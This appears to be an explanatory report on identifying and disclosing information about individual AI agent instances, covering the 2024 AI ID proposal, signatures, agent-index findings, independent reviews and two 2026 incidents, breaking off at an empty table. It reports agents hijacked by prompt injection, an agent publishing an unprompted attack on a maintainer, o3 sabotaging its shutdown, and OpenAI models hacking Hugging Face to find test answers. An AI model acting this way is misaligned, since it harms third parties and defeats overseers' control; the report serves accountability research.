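# Disclosing information about individual AI instances to users and third parties

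## Why users and outsiders cannot check the AI system in front of them

An AI instance is a particular copy of an AI system. Disclosure means telling the people, businesses and programs that deal with that copy which product it is, who runs it, who set it to work, what instructions it follows, and what evidence supports any claim that it is safe. Most published information about AI describes products in general, and a person dealing with one copy usually cannot tell whether that information applies to it.

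Suppose a small hotel receives a request through its booking form for six rooms for three nights in May. The sender asks the hotel to hold the rooms without a deposit and to send the door code in advance because the guests will arrive late. The sender is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts with little supervision, for example by browsing, buying or writing to people. The manager may suspect this but cannot confirm it. The manager also cannot find out whose product the agent is, or whether a customer really wants these rooms, since the agent might be holding rooms at five hotels in order to cancel four. The agent may even be following instructions that someone else planted in a web page it read. If forty more requests arrive overnight, the manager does not know whom to contact.

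Several companies and pieces of software are involved in that request. The model is the trained network that produces outputs, such as one version of Claude or GPT. A travel company has built a booking assistant on the model by adding instructions, tools for searching and paying, and safeguards; the whole product is the system. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that runs the system as a service for users. The model vendor is the company that hosts the model and keeps the logs of calls to it. One firm can be both deployer and vendor. The operator is the customer who set the assistant to work and holds the account it runs on. The hotel is a third party, neither user nor deployer, but it loses money if the booking is fake.

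The message to the hotel came from an instance, which is one running case of the system. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance its own identifier and defines an instance as tied to one user and one history of interaction. One chat session is roughly one instance, though under the paper's definition regenerating a reply also starts a new one. A popular assistant may have many thousands of instances running at once.

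### From the published document to the running instance

If the manager guesses the product correctly, they may find a system card (or a model card, for a model alone), which developers often publish to explain what the system is for, how they tested it and where it fell short. The card describes the system in general, but the behaviour of the instance that wrote to the hotel also depends on the travel company's standing instructions, the customer's request, the tools it can use and whatever it has stored in memory from earlier sessions. The travel company may also have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the company's own data). An outsider may also have hijacked the session by prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or an email that the model then treats as an instruction.

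Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse the agent's tools without changing the model. They add that the same model can give different outputs on identical inputs, so even with a complete description of the configuration, the hotel could only estimate how likely the agent is to behave in a given way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the set-up can matter. It covers four tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, and their instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation.

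The manager's guess about the product may be wrong. A request can include an AI system's name as a line of text, but Chan and colleagues note that any attacker can write the same line. Even an honest sender may be mistaken about which model it is running, because a service can advertise one model and answer with another without saying so. Otsuka and colleagues call a model card a disclosure rather than a credential, because nothing in it lets a reader confirm that the deployed model is the one on the card.

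Account keys, the password-like codes that programs use to log in to one another's services, usually identify only a user or a device, and only to the service that issued the key. Even within the firm that owns an agent, they may not distinguish one agent from another. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations run their agents on shared keys and only 21.9 percent treat each agent as a separate identity.

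Documentation also goes out of date. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 after the first one, but Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, it had not updated the GPT-4 system card since the initial release. Customers who read the card that spring were reading about an earlier version of the model.

The developer chooses most of the tests behind a safety claim, runs them and writes up the results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not even make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but she says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

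### What the makers of agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this information is public. It covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each, which the researchers filled in from public documents and correspondence with the developers. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. The gaps were largest among agents sold to businesses for automating office work (66 percent of the safety entries blank) and smallest among chat assistants (44 percent). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

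For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Where safety documents existed, they mostly described the underlying model. The Index names four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), although one of its case studies counts only two. The distinction between model and agent matters because nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models that somebody else wraps in tools and instructions. A typical case is HubSpot's Breeze, a kit businesses use to assemble their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of the kit, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators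 who rely on them.

The counts most relevant to the hotel's difficulty are those on whether agents identify themselves. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI, and the platforms sold to businesses generally leave that duty to the customer. Seven agents publish a stable user-agent string (the text that identifies web software to a website) and the internet addresses they send from, so a website can compare the two. Six use a string like that of an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like a person browsing. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in a way a website could check.

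A blank means only that the researchers found no public information, so a test may still have taken place. They ran no tests of their own and read documents only in English and Mandarin. Their count stops at 31 December 2025, so some developers will have published more since. They did give every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23 percent replied in any form, and four companies offered substantive comments. Even if a developer did run a test, an outsider such as the hotel cannot use the results unless they are published.

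### What outside reviewers see

Independent evaluators can examine an AI system more closely than the people who use or deal with it can, but their access varies. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, tested it through a programming interface, with a small amount of extra information from the company. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from 38 of its hardest software tasks, so its view that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend relied partly on what Anthropic had told it.

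Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, includes a long argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

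The last point is the most relevant to outsiders, because a careful reader of the public report would have formed a better opinion of the monitoring than the reviewers did and could not have noticed the difference. The reviewers described their own review as fairly light, and it relied on that one report, so they too were working from the developer's account. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

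Anthropic withholds some material from the public because it could help malicious actors, and other material, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Instead of publishing this material, the company has begun giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee, on the understanding that METR will publish its conclusions.

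Giving outside reviewers deep access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and covered the models of 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It helps that readers can now compare METR's judgement with Anthropic's, but they still have to take much of it on trust. None of this work was designed to assess a particular deployment, such as a booking assistant that a travel company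 has built on one of those models.

### Notices, marks, documents and instance information

People use the word "disclosure" for several things, some of which would help the hotel much more than others. One is a notice, which informs people that they are dealing with an AI but does not identify which one. European law now requires such notices in many situations. From a notice, the manager would learn only that no human wrote the request.

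AI-made text, pictures and recordings can carry a mark, such as a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content itself) or a record of origin attached to the file. If the agent sent the hotel a scanned passport, a mark could show that an AI system had generated the picture. These marks ordinarily contain no information about the particular system, although a developer could include an identifier. They are also uncommon among agents. Staufer and colleagues found support for watermarking generated media in three of the 30 agents.

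Documentation such as a system card describes an AI product as a class. Information about an instance would cover the particular system a person is dealing with, including an identifier, the deployer's name, and perhaps a record of earlier complaints or a check for prompt injection in the current session. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of a particular aircraft, while a Boeing 747 handbook describes every aircraft of that type. Documentation and instance information work best together, since an identifier can link to both the system card and the instance's own record.

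### Digital signatures

This information is of little use if an impostor can type it. The usual remedy is a digital signature, a code made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key. The travel company would generate the two keys together, publish the public one and keep the private one secret, because a thief who obtained it could sign anything. For each outgoing request, the company's software computes a short code from the private key and the exact text of the request, and attaches the code. The hotel's software then checks the code using the text and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key made the code and nobody has altered the text since. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The hotel still needs assurance that the public key belongs to the travel company, which it might get from the company's website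 or from a trusted body that vouches for keys.

The signature also has to bind the certificate to a specific request or instance. Otherwise, if the travel company signs a general certificate saying that its assistant has passed a security test, an impostor can copy the signed certificate and attach it to its own request. A statement is verifiable when it is protected against both forgery and this kind of misattribution.

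A verifiable statement can still be inaccurate. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifiability from accuracy and leave accuracy outside their proposal, since an identifiable author may still have made a mistake. If OpenAI had signed its GPT-4 system card, a reader in April 2024 could have confirmed that the card was genuine, but it would still have been out of date. Similarly, the hotel might confirm that the travel company vouches for its assistant's security test without knowing whether the test was any good or whether the company has changed the assistant since. Answering those questions requires an audit, a new test or other evidence from outside the statement.

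Companies, standards bodies and governments have tried a range of remedies, which can be compared on four questions. The first is what they disclose, which may be only that an AI is involved, or a company's name, a test result, or the instructions the agent is following. The second is whether the information describes a model, a system or an instance, because a finding about a model may not hold for a system built on it or for an instance that somebody has hijacked. The third is who receives the information, because the police may need the name of an agent's operator when a hotel has no right to it. The fourth is how the recipient can check the information, other than by taking the supplier's word for it.

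## The proposal to give every AI instance an ID

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed that whoever runs an AI system should give each instance an ID and pass that ID to everyone the instance deals with. For example, a hotel manager who receives a booking request from an AI assistant would also receive a code that refers to that one assistant working for one customer, and some facts about the assistant. The proposal mainly concerns digital assistants that take directions from a user, usually in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues describe a range of possible designs but commit to few of them.

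### What an ID contains

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a string unique to one instance. It could be random or encode useful information, such as the exact time the instance started running. An attribute is any other information that might be relevant to the instance. The ID can contain an attribute, such as the deployer's name, or link to it, which makes more sense for attributes such as a growing database of incidents.

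Chan and colleagues group attributes into behaviour, properties, context and relationships. Behaviour covers past events, such as incidents. Properties include the contents of a system card and evaluation results. Context is the material the instance works from, such as its standing instructions and external memory, where a reader might find a jailbreak (text written to get a model past its safeguards). Relationships cover the instance that created this one, if any, and any instances it has created or is running.

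The hotel would want to know about an instance's behaviour and properties before accepting its booking. Relationships matter more once something has gone wrong. Suppose a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many others, each to influence one person. An investigator with only one of the messages could follow the link from the instance that wrote it to the one that started the campaign.

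Any of these attributes can cover a narrower or a wider group. An incident record might list only the incidents of this instance, those of all instances whose standing instructions contain something harmful, or those of one user. It might list incidents with one kind of counterparty, such as every incident involving a hospital and the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024. It might also list all incidents with that version, or with every version of GPT-4. How informative a clean record is depends on how wide a group it covers. An instance that a customer started ten minutes ago will have no incidents of its own, so the hotel would learn more from the system's record. Chan and colleagues expect incident records for single instances to become more useful as agents begin to act on their own for long periods.

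An AI instance's ID could work like an aircraft's tail number, under which an airline can file maintenance records for the whole aircraft and for its separate parts. Serial numbers on consumer goods similarly help manufacturers recall products and courts decide who is liable for them. Both comparisons are limited because a user can split an AI instance in two by pressing a button, whereas an aircraft or a product remains a single object.

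In the suggested first version, the deployer would provide only links to a system card, to a database of incidents involving the system, and to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The card and the database describe the whole system, so only the links between instances require telling one instance from another. Chan and colleagues present these links as a simple way to test whether instance-level identification is worthwhile.

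### Who receives the ID, and for how long

Primary parties receive the ID while dealing with the instance. A customer might see it by moving the mouse over an icon in the chat window. A hotel's booking software would receive it as part of the request, and another company's agent would receive it with every message. Secondary parties, such as auditors and regulators, obtain the ID later from records or from someone who dealt with the instance. A data breach or legal investigation can also expose IDs without the deployer intending it.

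An ID often has to pass through several companies to reach the people it would help. If the travel company builds its assistant on another deployer's system, it should pass on that deployer's ID or copy the information into its own ID. A bank that makes a payment for an agent should show the agent's ID to whoever receives the money.

Not everyone should see every attribute. If an ID contains the customer's legal identity, perhaps only government authorities should be able to see that part. Standing instructions are harder, because they may contain both private details about the customer and the jailbreak that the hotel would want to know about. A deployer could process the text and release only the relevant finding, such as the presence of a jailbreak. Even so, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to stop recipients from passing information on.

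The proposal does not specify how long an ID should remain accessible after its instance stops running. A hotel might not discover until May that a booking an instance made in January was fake, long after the session ended. Storage costs limit how long IDs can be kept, and the required period may also depend on the field of use, just as financial institutions must keep records for fixed periods.

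### Four conditions for trusting an ID

The hotel can trust an ID only if it arrives unaltered and comes from the author it names. The encryption that already protects most web traffic should prevent tampering, in which an attacker alters the ID on the way. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and puts the travel company's name on it. A digital signature prevents this if the hotel has the company's real public key.

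The ID must also belong to the instance that presents it. In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine signed ID to another agent, so the deployer has to bind the ID to the message it accompanies. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard that binds signed statements about origin to pictures and other content, as an example of how to do this. An ID scheme that withstands all three attacks counts as verifiable. The remaining condition is that the hotel trusts the author, which Chan and colleagues leave to others to address.

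Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with access to an agent's software package or key can duplicate the agent indefinitely, and that cryptography cannot distinguish the copies. If a thief copies the key with which an instance proves its ID, the thief's agent will pass the same checks. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing an instance's uniqueness requires tying it to particular hardware. Without such a tie, an ID is unique only as long as the deployer keeps its keys safe and never issues the same ID twice.

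If investigators relied heavily on IDs that attackers could forge, they might accuse an innocent user whose ID someone else had used, and that user might lack the expertise to explain what had happened. Chan and colleagues therefore say that IDs should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation, and that everyone with access to an ID should be able to see when it has been compromised.

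### One assistant through several changes

The simplest identifier in the proposal has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it belongs to one instance. For example, if the travel company's system is `trip4`, a customer's chat could be `trip4:a17`. The table uses invented names to follow that chat under the rules Chan and colleagues suggest.

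| Event | What happens to the IDs | Links |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts two sub-agents, one on the same system and one with another company | `trip4:a17` stays; `trip4:b02` and `rooms9:c31` are new | Each sub-agent to `trip4:a17`, and `trip4:a17` to each of them |
| The customer closes the chat and reloads it the next day | `trip4:a17` stays | No change |
| The customer regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | `trip4:d58` and `trip4:e90` are new | Both to `trip4:a17` |
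| The travel company fine-tunes the assistant | `trip5` is a new system identifier | `trip5` to `trip4` |

The travel company can easily record links to sub-agents on its own platform, where its software can detect one instance creating another. The sub-agent at the other company is harder to link, because that company would have to accept the parent's ID and include it in the new one. According to Otsuka and colleagues, as of April 2026 there was no production-ready standard for tracing a task back to the person who set it, in a form that every service along the way could verify, once the task had passed from one agent to a second and then a third.

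A reloaded chat would keep its ID because its past incidents and context still help explain what it does. This suggestion is tentative, and a deployer could instead assign a new ID and link it to the old one. Regeneration is different because it produces two conversations with a shared past. After the split, neither affects the other unless they interact or change the same thing, such as the customer's bank account. A complaint about one branch is therefore weak evidence of how the other has behaved since, although an incident from before the split may be relevant to both.

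Fine-tuning can change how every later session behaves, so it calls for a new system identifier. The same applies if the company replaces the underlying model. A description of the tuning data would help outsiders, but the users who supplied the data may expect it to stay private.

Instances can also merge. If the travel company combines two running instances into a third, the third should have a new ID with links to both, because the originals may keep running separately. These links are less reliable when users try to break them. A user could combine the outputs of two hosted instances with software at home, and neither deployer would notice. Copying the text of an old chat into a new one is even easier, and produces a near-duplicate with no link to the original instance. A deployer could look for similar inputs from the same user, but Chan and colleagues consider such monitoring invasive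 and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

### Three scenarios and the alternatives

Chan and colleagues illustrate the benefits with three imaginary cases, and they say for each how people might manage without IDs.

In one case, an agent that recommends films and products across many websites begins to malfunction. It posts spam in forums and overloads services with malformed requests, and its user does not notice. Each service reports the agent's ID to the deployer, which investigates the complaints about that instance and can shut it down. Without IDs, a service could cancel the agent's access key and block its internet address, but the agent could continue on other sites, and the key would not help anyone connect the complaints. The services could instead alert the user, but that works only if the user is paying attention. IDs help here because they let the one company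 able to stop the agent connect reports from separate services. They should also work when an outsider has hijacked the agent, provided the deployer's software attaches the ID and the model cannot remove it. Chan and colleagues concede that the deployer might not respond and that the damage from such disruption may be small.

In another case, a user is about to send sensitive information to somebody else's agent and fears that it has been compromised by prompt injection. A trusted third party reads the agent's interaction history, finds no injected instructions and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The third party could just as well send the certificate straight to the user, who would still need an identifier to match it to the agent but not an ID with other attributes. The third party also has to read the whole history, which may be highly personal. It could instead run behavioural tests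 on the agent and link the results to the ID. With either method, the certificate describes the agent only at the time of the check, and the next web page the agent reads could contain an injection.

In the last case, a scammer sets up an agent that creates sub-agents, some of them run by other deployers, and has them telephone victims. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, obtain a warrant for their logs if necessary, and follow the links to the original agent and its user. Without IDs, the police could trace the callers' internet addresses through their internet providers. Chan and colleagues judge that IDs might only save time here and would not necessarily enable an otherwise impossible investigation. Even that seems optimistic, since scammers have an incentive to choose deployers that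 issue no IDs or to run the agents on their own computers. The telephone company could refuse calls from agents without IDs, but it would first have to recognise that the caller is an agent.

On this evidence the proposal is strongest against accidents and negligence, where nobody is trying to hide.

### Adoption and exclusion

Presenting an ID mostly benefits other people, so users and deployers need a reason to do it. Chan and colleagues expect pressure from governments, from online services and from large companies that prefer to deal with identifiable agents. A service could limit requests from visitors without an ID enough to slow down an AI agent but hardly affect a human. It could also ask for an ID from any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA (a test meant to separate humans from software), though Chan and colleagues regard this as a stopgap because software keeps getting better at passing.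 Governments could require IDs for the most consequential services, such as large financial transactions and services through which an AI can contact people.

People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue IDs. If services required IDs, these users would have to move to a commercial deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest that something like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections, could issue IDs to such agents, but they leave the details to future work. This gap matters because anyone can download a capable open-weight model, and malicious users are especially likely to want one. A free automatic service could also verify very little about an agent. For example, it could confirm that the same key signed two messages, but not what instructions the agent was following.

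Recipients may ignore IDs, as many internet users ignore signs that a site is untrustworthy. They may also misread an ID, because even specialists find evaluation results hard to interpret. In some cases, software could decide for people whether to deal with an AI system, as browsers do when they reject websites with invalid certificates, but nobody has established what information would justify a refusal. The information in an ID may also be wrong or out of date, and regular audits are the suggested remedy.

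A user with a good record might also lend their ID to somebody else's agent, though the borrower might ruin the user's reputation. Alternatively, the user could use the ID to buy something for someone else, much as an adult buys alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily track or prevent that.

If IDs became common, agents that had them might deal only with one another, which could shut agents without IDs out of much of the digital economy. Users would then have little choice but to accept the drawbacks of IDs, including the loss of privacy from linking an agent to a person. Businesses could record an ID across many interactions, much as cookies track people across websites, and then try to influence what the agent buys for its user. Services might also rank users by characteristics that only correlate with fraud, and so turn people away unfairly.

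The recommendation is for limited experiments in settings where AI systems can do a lot in the world, such as moving money or contacting people. A service might limit the rate of requests from instances without IDs, but it should still let them in. That is a sensible precaution because little is known about the effects, but a scammer who can tolerate slower service doesn't need an ID.

### What the 2025 paper changed

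In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat the ID as one of several external systems that could shape what agents do, much as traffic lights and speed cameras shape driving. They move two of the ID's possible contents into separate systems, identity binding and certification. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. Certification provides ways to make, check and withdraw claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID needs only an identifier, but it can also present certificates and bound identities to whoever deals with the agent. The paper compares it to a process ID, the number an operating system uses to monitor or restrict one running program.

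Dividing the work this way makes it easier to see which part has failed, since an identifier can work while the certificate attached to it is worthless. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy certification to websites and often performed none of the checks it claimed to make. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A bad site has more to gain from a certificate than a good one, and if certifiers were careless, certified agents could also turn out to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

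The later paper also discusses attackers in more detail. If the activity records linked to an ID leaked, attackers could identify agents that handle a lot of money, find out which websites those agents visit, and plant prompt injections there. They could also steal the IDs.

Adoption also looks harder in this account. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its owner immediately. The paper notes that organisations with few resources might therefore start with other tools. A website that serves both ordinary software and agents cannot require an ID from every program, because ordinary programs have none. It could instead offer agents a separate entrance with faster service and require an ID there.

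Something close to an instance ID now exists inside large companies. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system called SPIFFE, which issues short-lived credentials to individual running programs after checking where and how each one is running, and they report that the company Block uses it in production. The credential shows that a process is trusted, but it can't be used to predict what the process will do next. Much less exists between organisations. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues still list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safety measures depend on.

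### The problem of the swapped model

An operator could obtain a valid identity, build a good reputation, and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that existing schemes allow this because they treat identity as a label that outsiders vouch for. They criticise other proposals for agent identity, but the objection applies equally to the 2024 proposal, which requires a new system identifier when the underlying model changes. A dishonest deployer could keep using the old identifier after changing the model.

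As a remedy, Ramil and colleagues propose including a fingerprint of the model (a short code computed from the model, which changes if anyone alters it) in the agent's identity, and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what that model should produce. They would also link each agent to a responsible human through a grant of authority that expires. The behavioural check is needed because an operator can publish the fingerprint of one model while running another. But the check will be uncertain because a model's outputs vary, and the design doesn't assume special hardware that could prove which model is running. They are right about the weakness, but their remedy would probably make swapping models riskier for the operator without ruling it out.

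### Whether the instance is the right unit

Lawyers and philosophers have since questioned whether an instance is the right thing to identify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets a Claude assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with small Qwen agents that examine nearby networks. The FBI arrives three months later because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

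Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in such a case. Establishing thin identity means connecting each action to a human who might be responsible for it. Establishing thick identity means telling AI agents apart as actors with goals of their own, so that the law could penalise the agent itself. They say the 2024 ID proposal could solve the first problem but not the second. In the household's case, investigators might be able to use IDs with parent links to trace the vanished Qwen agents to whoever set them to work, provided every company involved had kept the records.

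They want thick identity because the responsible human often could not have foreseen or prevented what an agent did. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. The law may hold the employer liable in some cases, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee. A penalty works only if it affects whoever made the decision, which they illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's misdeeds and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, they have to be punished together.

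Instances of a model might all share one goal, in which case shutting down a single instance achieves little, or each might pursue only its own task. Agents built on different companies' models might act as one. An agent might also persist while its owner gradually replaces its model, instructions and memory. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true by inspecting the model, because researchers still understand little of what goes on inside it. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research as evidence that the boundaries between AIs matter in practice. In those experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, but it resisted less when its instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". This is suggestive, although a model can react to a change of wording for many reasons.

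Their solution is for the law to create an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run, so that nobody has to count instances. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys, and the AI managing it would hold the private key. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other instances. For example, one instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the permission, and would not need to know whether it had dealt with the same instance the day before.

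Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from this arrangement over time. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so a manager would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. This is the most speculative part of the argument. It assumes that AI managers would protect the corporation's assets much as human founders would, and the prediction can't be tested because no A-corps exist. Thin identity does not depend on this prediction, because a registry that connects keys to owners would help to trace an action even if the managers never responded to penalties.

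The two proposals also differ on whether registration should be compulsory. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through a registered A-corp whenever they do anything economically significant, and should require businesses to check. Voluntary registration would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who had no choice in the matter, and some buyers and sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Owners' names could stay hidden from the other party in ordinary dealings, just as a shop can accept a card without knowing much about its holder. A lighter version would apply the requirement only in fields such as finance and healthcare. The full version would leave little room for the unregistered agents that Chan and colleagues want services to keep admitting.

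The schemes are technically more similar than they look, because an A-corp's permissions would leave a signed record of which instance did what. They differ most when an outsider hijacks an agent. Arbel and colleagues treat anything done with the A-corp's valid credentials as the A-corp's act, and its owners cannot argue that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. This gives the hotel a definite party to sue and the owners a strong reason to guard their keys. But if somebody hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a web page, the hotel and the travel company's customer may both be victims, and a court would need the history of that particular session to pursue the attacker.

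## Two incidents in which the victims could not tell whose agent it was

In February 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software developer. In July, a large group of agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. None of these agents carried the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues had proposed, so the victims had to try to identify whose they were from the traces they left. Both victims made little progress until someone on the agents' side contacted them.

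### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In the second week of February, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the submission. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had set that task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent running the account responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it from the closed submission. Shambaugh's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) records what he could find out over the following days.

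The attacker was fairly obviously an AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who linked to the story on 12 February, thought the submission was clearly AI-generated. He also noticed a row of crab and lobster emoji on the profile, a sign of OpenClaw, a program for running an agent on one's own computer. The agent identified itself as an OpenClaw agent too, so Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from a notice that he was dealing with an AI. He did not know who had set the agent up, which model it called or what its instructions were.

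The agent's instructions might have shown whether a person had ordered the attack. An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator sets up and the agent can edit as it runs. In his second post, Shambaugh considered that somebody might have told the agent to retaliate, or that the agent might have written its post unprompted, influenced by instructions in the file to be resourceful and have opinions. A copy of the file would not have settled the question, because it would not show who had written each line.

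Shambaugh asked readers for statistics on the account's activity, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it told him almost nothing about the operator. When he sorted the activity by time of day, it seemed to reflect the habits of the American users the agent was replying to. The agent's own statements were no clearer, since it mentioned guidance from its operator and claimed to have deployed itself in the same comment.

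Shambaugh then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous but had to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled those accounts could do both, so Shambaugh would know the message was genuine without learning who sent it.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously on the agent's blog and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand,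 but did not explain why the agent had kept running for those six days. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account went quiet.

Outsiders cannot check most of this story. Shambaugh points out that the operator may have invented it, including the published copy of SOUL.md. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Even the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the file.

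### What would have helped Shambaugh

On the first day, Shambaugh mainly needed to reach somebody who could take the post down and stop the agent from writing another. An address that forwarded messages to the operator would have been enough. A court hearing a defamation claim would need the operator's name, but GitHub or another intermediary could hold it until then. The model's name would have been less useful because the agent used several models, although each vendor might have been able to find its part of the activity in its logs.

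About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. Some of those commenters might have been more sceptical if they had known that the agent's instructions called it "a scientific programming God".

In the same week, Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh contrasts this with his experience of the agent, because readers knew whom to blame for the article and the site had a reputation to protect.

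An ID scheme would probably have missed MJ Rathbun, which had no deployer to issue an ID and an operator who wished to stay hidden. Attaching information to the GitHub account is more promising. The agent needed the account to submit code, so contact details held by GitHub would have remained valid even if the agent was acting against its operator's wishes. Shambaugh wants similar rules that would make operators liable, make ownership traceable, and require platforms to enforce both. But GitHub could apply such rules only to accounts it knew belonged to agents, and another operator might present an agent's account as a person's.

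Having the operator's contact details might also have made little difference here, because the operator already knew about the problem. The agent had reported the angry reactions to its post, and the operator replied "you should act more professional" and left it running. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. For a complaint from Shambaugh to work, the operator would have needed some obligation to act on it.

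### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company recognised the intruder as AI because it had carried out many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived machines. The company did not know whose system it was or which model it used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

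Neither suggestion was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. The table shows what each company knew at each stage, based mainly on OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
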